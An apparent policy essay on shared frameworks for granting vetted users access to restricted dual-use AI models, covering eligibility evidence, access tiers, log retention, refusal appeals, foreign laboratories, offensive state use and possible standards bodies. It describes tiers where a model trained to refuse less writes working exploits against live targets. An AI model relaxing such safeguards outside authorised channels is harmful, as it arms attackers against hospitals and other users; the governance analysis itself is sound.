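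An applicant's description of her own purpose is weak evidence. The framework should call for confirmation from someone else who would be harmed if that description were false, such as the owner of the system she wants to test or the funder of her research.

In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. If the criteria described what an organisation does, the hospital could work out for itself whether it qualified. It can't do that with the present label, which Hurel calls a political designation used in place of a technical one.

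Half of the ten academic programmes that Lavinda studied accept only certain types of institution. That rule is quick to apply, but it excludes people without an institution, however trustworthy they are. A framework could instead treat an applicant's employer as one source of evidence of trustworthiness and accept other evidence in its place. It would also need a rule for ranking the applicants who pass, since there may be more of them than places.

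### Safeguards at each tier

In May 2026 OpenAI published an example of how its three levels of access differed. When asked to write a working exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary model declined or offered something safer, such as a scanner that finds out-of-date software. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to demonstrate it on, but declined to test the exploit on a live target. The third, GPT-5.5-Cyber, wrote a program for attacking live targets and showed that it worked by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

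These levels separate checking for a flaw, demonstrating it in isolation and preparing an attack on a live system. A shared framework could define its tiers by activities like these, so that a tier meant the same thing at every company, which it currently doesn't. Individuals can join OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, whose model wrote an exploit in the example, but the only tier Anthropic opens to individuals stops at checking whether a vulnerability is real. The difference may be justified if Anthropic's model is more dangerous, but neither company has to explain it.

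OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer on account security. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to have a phishing-resistant login, which a fake website can't trick them into giving away. Anthropic gave those in its lowest tier until 15 December to adopt the same protection. A shared framework could include this requirement almost unchanged.

### Hurel's security principles

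In her commentary for RUSI, Hurel proposes judging access by five principles that information security specialists have used for decades. Applied to the hospital, they would work roughly like this:

- Least privilege: a user gets the weakest access that will do the job. The hospital gets exploit development but keeps the biology safeguards.
- Need-to-know: only people whose work depends on the model can use it, in this case the engineers who test the repair.
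- Data minimisation: each side collects and keeps no more information than the purpose requires. The test system holds no patient records, and the developer deletes its logs once it no longer needs them to detect misuse.
- Time limits: access ends when the test does.
- Proportionality: the burden matches the danger. Testing one appointment system should not require the checks that a power grid would.

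Hurel applies the principles to the US executive order. She asks whether the government's early access covers only the capability under assessment or is open-ended, and whether anyone can revoke it, but nobody has answered publicly.

The principles can conflict. A developer that deleted its logs every evening would keep little data, but it would miss an attacker who spread his work over several weeks. Anthropic's default of keeping Mythos data for 30 days is one compromise. A shared framework would have to set a common retention period and state who may read the logs.

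Limits on users, duration and data retention also can't determine who deserves access. An agency could give a model to three named officers for two weeks, keep hardly any data, and still use it to spy on journalists. Whether the access is acceptable depends on its purpose.

### Oversight, refusals and reporting

The developer has to do most of the monitoring because it can see the requests. It can't see what the hospital does with an exploit afterwards, so the hospital has to answer for that. Depending on how one reads the terms, five to seven of Lavinda's ten programmes did not state who was liable for the use of the model.

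Someone should also check the developer's decisions. According to CNA (2026), the outside auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord will monitor model safety. A framework could also have them review a random sample of refusals.

Giving reasons for refusals takes staff time. Anthropic's programme of free credits for outside researchers sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week, and Anthropic reserves the right to reject them for any reason, without individual explanations. Applicants refused there miss out only on some credits. For restricted models, a reviewer could choose from a short published list of reasons, such as missing proof of who owns a system. This would take seconds, and an applicant such as a hospital would know what to fix.

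An appeal to a second employee would catch careless mistakes, but an outside panel is better placed to hear a complaint that the company favoured a large customer. The panel could start with appeals from the higher tiers, which have fewer applicants and where a wrong refusal is likely to do more harm.

A shared framework should specify two procedures for withdrawing access. A developer that suspects misuse should be able to close an account at once and explain afterwards. If it wants to end access for another reason, such as a change in its business, it should give notice. Kembery and Reed suggest reducing the burden on users who lose access. For instance, the hospital might get time to finish its test.

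Public reporting is the least developed part of the US system. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The order also does not let anyone obtain the criteria or results through a freedom of information request.

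Kembery and Reed propose that companies write a full policy for internal use, a shorter summary for the public and a memo for officials. The public also needs figures on how many people applied, how long they waited and why companies refused some of them, broken down by country and type of applicant. These totals would help an attacker very little, and they could reveal a pattern that no single applicant can see. Lavinda would also include figures on how many recipients ever use their access and how soon they start.

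### An independent security researcher

Suppose a researcher suspects a flaw in a widely used open-source library and wants an exploit to convince its maintainers that the flaw is real. Her purpose is legitimate under every proposal that permits defensive research. The usual proof of authorisation is permission from the system's owner, but this doesn't fit her case because she is testing a copy of the library on her own computer. The framework should treat such testing as authorised.

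Eligibility rules decide whether she can get an exploit from Mythos, and Anthropic's exclude her because she has no organisation. A framework that accepted other evidence could let maintainers vouch for her if she had sent them good reports. The developer would confirm her identity and monitor her use, as in the scheme from *Asymmetry by Design*. She would work in an isolated environment, with only exploit development switched on, and her access would end once the maintainers had fixed the flaw.

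There would still be some risk, because no employer supervises her. Over time, developers could measure how often verified individuals misuse their access, but that wouldn't settle how much misuse to accept in return for keeping security research open to people without employers. People who value that openness differently could accept different levels of risk, so the framework has to specify one. A researcher with no record is a harder case. She could start at the lowest tier and build a record there, though it might take her months to reach the tool she needs now.

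### A vaccine laboratory abroad

Suppose a public laboratory in Senegal wants to use Mythos to redesign the shell of a harmless virus that carries its vaccine into cells. The ability to design viral shells is dual-use, so the framework covers it. The purpose is easy to accept, and OpenAI already lists vaccine development among its examples of permitted biology work. An international funder such as CEPI could confirm that the project exists, and a biosafety officer could confirm how the laboratory handles viruses.

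The laboratory's location is the difficulty. In September, Anthropic was still working with US officials to add foreign partners to its biology programme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether the unpublished US framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments, and a public laboratory might count as part of a foreign government.

A framework could exclude certain countries or require an assessment of the danger in each case. In October Anthropic listed two considerations that suit the second approach: whether somebody could divert the capability, and whether somebody could compel the user to hand over access. A reviewer can investigate both by asking who has the logins and what local law lets the authorities demand. If the risk of giving a laboratory access is too high, the developer could run the analysis itself and send back only the designs the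 laboratory needs. The laboratory may object, since Anthropic develops drugs and would see an unpublished vaccine.

Suppose the laboratory is exactly as safe as one in Boston and only one place is left. The evidence can't settle whether an American developer, or the US government, may put American patients first. If the framework gives all patients equal weight, location matters only as evidence of risk. If it lets countries favour their own citizens, the laboratory may lose the place to a less valuable project. If the framework doesn't address the question, whichever official reviews the list will have to decide.

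### A government agency that wants to attack

An intelligence agency that wanted to use a model to break into another government's network would pass most of the framework's tests. Nobody doubts its identity, it vets its staff thoroughly, and it probably protects its computers better than any hospital. It could also satisfy Hurel's five principles.

This agency's purpose sets it apart. The cyber programmes require permission from the target's owner, which the agency will never get. The framework would need an explicit exception for states to admit the agency.

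The case for an exception is that some attacks protect people. An agency that disabled a ransomware gang's servers might prevent more harm to hospitals than software repairs would. A ban might also achieve little, because a powerful state could build its own model or pressure a developer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests.

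The case against giving these agencies access is that an agency planning an attack has a reason to keep the software flaws it finds secret, which leaves everyone else who runs the same software exposed. The paper for Aspen Digital mentions that the United States and some other governments have procedures for deciding when to disclose a flaw instead of exploiting it. A framework could require any agency that uses a restricted model to find a flaw to follow such a procedure. It could also require a legal basis for each operation, limits on attacking targets such as power stations and hospitals, and review by a court or a committee of legislators.

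These conditions would exclude an agency that is accountable to nobody. They don't settle whether breaking into another state's systems is ever legitimate, or which states may do it. A neutral rule, such as one that admits any operation lawful in the agency's own country, would admit America's rivals as well as its allies. A rule that admitted only allies would be foreign policy, and other countries would have no reason to sign it. A widely shared framework could probably do no more than keep offensive uses out of the programmes for defenders and require developers to disclose that they supply agencies for such uses.

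### Who could write and maintain it?

The Frontier Model Forum has the advantage that the companies already cooperate there. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The members could extend this agreement to cover warnings about suspicious applicants. The Forum can also draft common standards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reported that it has published a first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The companies in the White House Accord also agreed to coordinate through the Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). But the Forum's members would be writing rules for their own customers and competitors, and rejected applicants would have no vote.

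Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch another body by early 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They modeled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Access is not on that list, and nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but the companies plan to operate without government oversight. They had wanted some, but the executive order that would have provided it did not win enough support in the administration.

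The international network of government AI institutes, including CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, has technical knowledge that an ordinary regulator would take years to acquire, and its members don't sell models. But each member answers to its own government, and Hurel observes that both of these institutes have moved towards national security work. She lists the network as one of several possible venues but notes that none has yet taken responsibility for government access.

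The reporting of software flaws offers standards bodies a useful precedent. People who found flaws once had no agreed way to report them. Some published them immediately, and some companies denied that the flaws existed. The paper for Aspen Digital describes how emergency response teams developed common practices that eventually became an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. A standards body could define terms and evidence for AI access in the same way, but it couldn't make a company give the hospital access. NIST also faces difficulty abroad because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which cut off foreign users in June.

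Only a statutory regulator could compel companies to follow the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reported that Australia announced plans for one on 10 November, with significant penalties. Companies would have to permit independent evaluation, report incidents and publish safety frameworks. The announcement gave no start date or thresholds, and the listed duties don't include fair access. An Australian regulator couldn't make the US government let an American developer supply an Australian hospital. In the United States, the June order authorises no mandatory licensing, so creating a regulator with the power to compel companies would probably require a new law.

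Each body lacks something that another has, so dividing the work makes more sense than waiting for one body that can do it all. A standards body could define the terms with the institutes' help, and the Forum could test them on real applications for access. Elected governments would decide which applicants get priority and set the penalties, and a panel outside the companies would hear appeals.

### Would standards come too late?

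The history of vulnerability reporting supports this objection. The first emergency response team was formed in 1988, but ISO did not publish its standard until 2014. A process that began with Mythos Preview and took even a tenth as long would finish after several generations of newer models had been released.

Hurel accepts that standards bodies are slow and proposes working in stages. Companies and governments would first agree on minimum disclosures: a shared vocabulary for access, published criteria for triggering a review, and published requirements for trusted status. Formal standards would follow. The first stage can be quick because nobody has to agree on the right criteria before publishing their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published some of theirs. Once companies publish their criteria, the hospital could compare them, and a company would find it harder to defend a rule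 that looked arbitrary next to a competitor's.

Recent examples suggest companies can agree quickly when they want to. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for responsible AI development, after about two months of negotiation, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. This is weak evidence, because broad principles are easier to agree on than rules about who gets a model. The jailbreak scale is a better comparison because it is technical and specific. Anthropic proposed a very similar scale in July, and the Forum had an industry-wide draft by the end of the year.

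A temporary arrangement may become permanent, though. Kembery and Reed warn that if companies implement access policies poorly, the policies could reduce support for legislation without making access more responsible. Setting an expiry date for the first stage would help, as would naming the body that must write the second.

### Would states accept common rules?

Governments are unlikely to let outsiders decide who can use a technology they regard as a weapon. The US government hasn't even published its framework, and a treaty that took these decisions away from it would have little chance of being adopted.

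Hurel asks for less than that. She accepts that national security access may need its own process, but wants governments to publish at least part of it as a template that others can adapt. Governments could use the same definitions and types of evidence while keeping separate lists of approved users. If their rules were compatible, one government could rely on another's check of the laboratory in Senegal instead of repeating it, and each could still refuse access.

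Governments also have reasons to want common rules. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reported. A group of British companies including BAE Systems plans to design a "fully sovereign" model, the kind of national alternative that Hurel expects to spread after the June cut-off. If she is right, unpredictable restrictions will drive customers away from American developers and reduce the US government's influence. Published rules would make access to American models more reliable while letting the US government keep its veto.

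Common rules could also protect companies. A developer would have a better reason to resist government pressure if it could point to a standard that all its competitors follow. Developers can also make some promises without waiting for governments. After the US tariff announcements of 2025, Microsoft promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. An AI company could make a similar promise to its foreign users, although the model might be outdated before the lawsuit ended.

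Agreement would be hardest to reach on offensive operations, where no major power is likely to submit its targets to a common rule. That is a reason to write separate rules for these operations, so that hospitals and vaccine laboratories don't have to wait for access until intelligence agencies agree. Governments could keep the right to refuse an applicant on security grounds, but they would have to record each refusal and show the evidence to a reviewer with security clearance.
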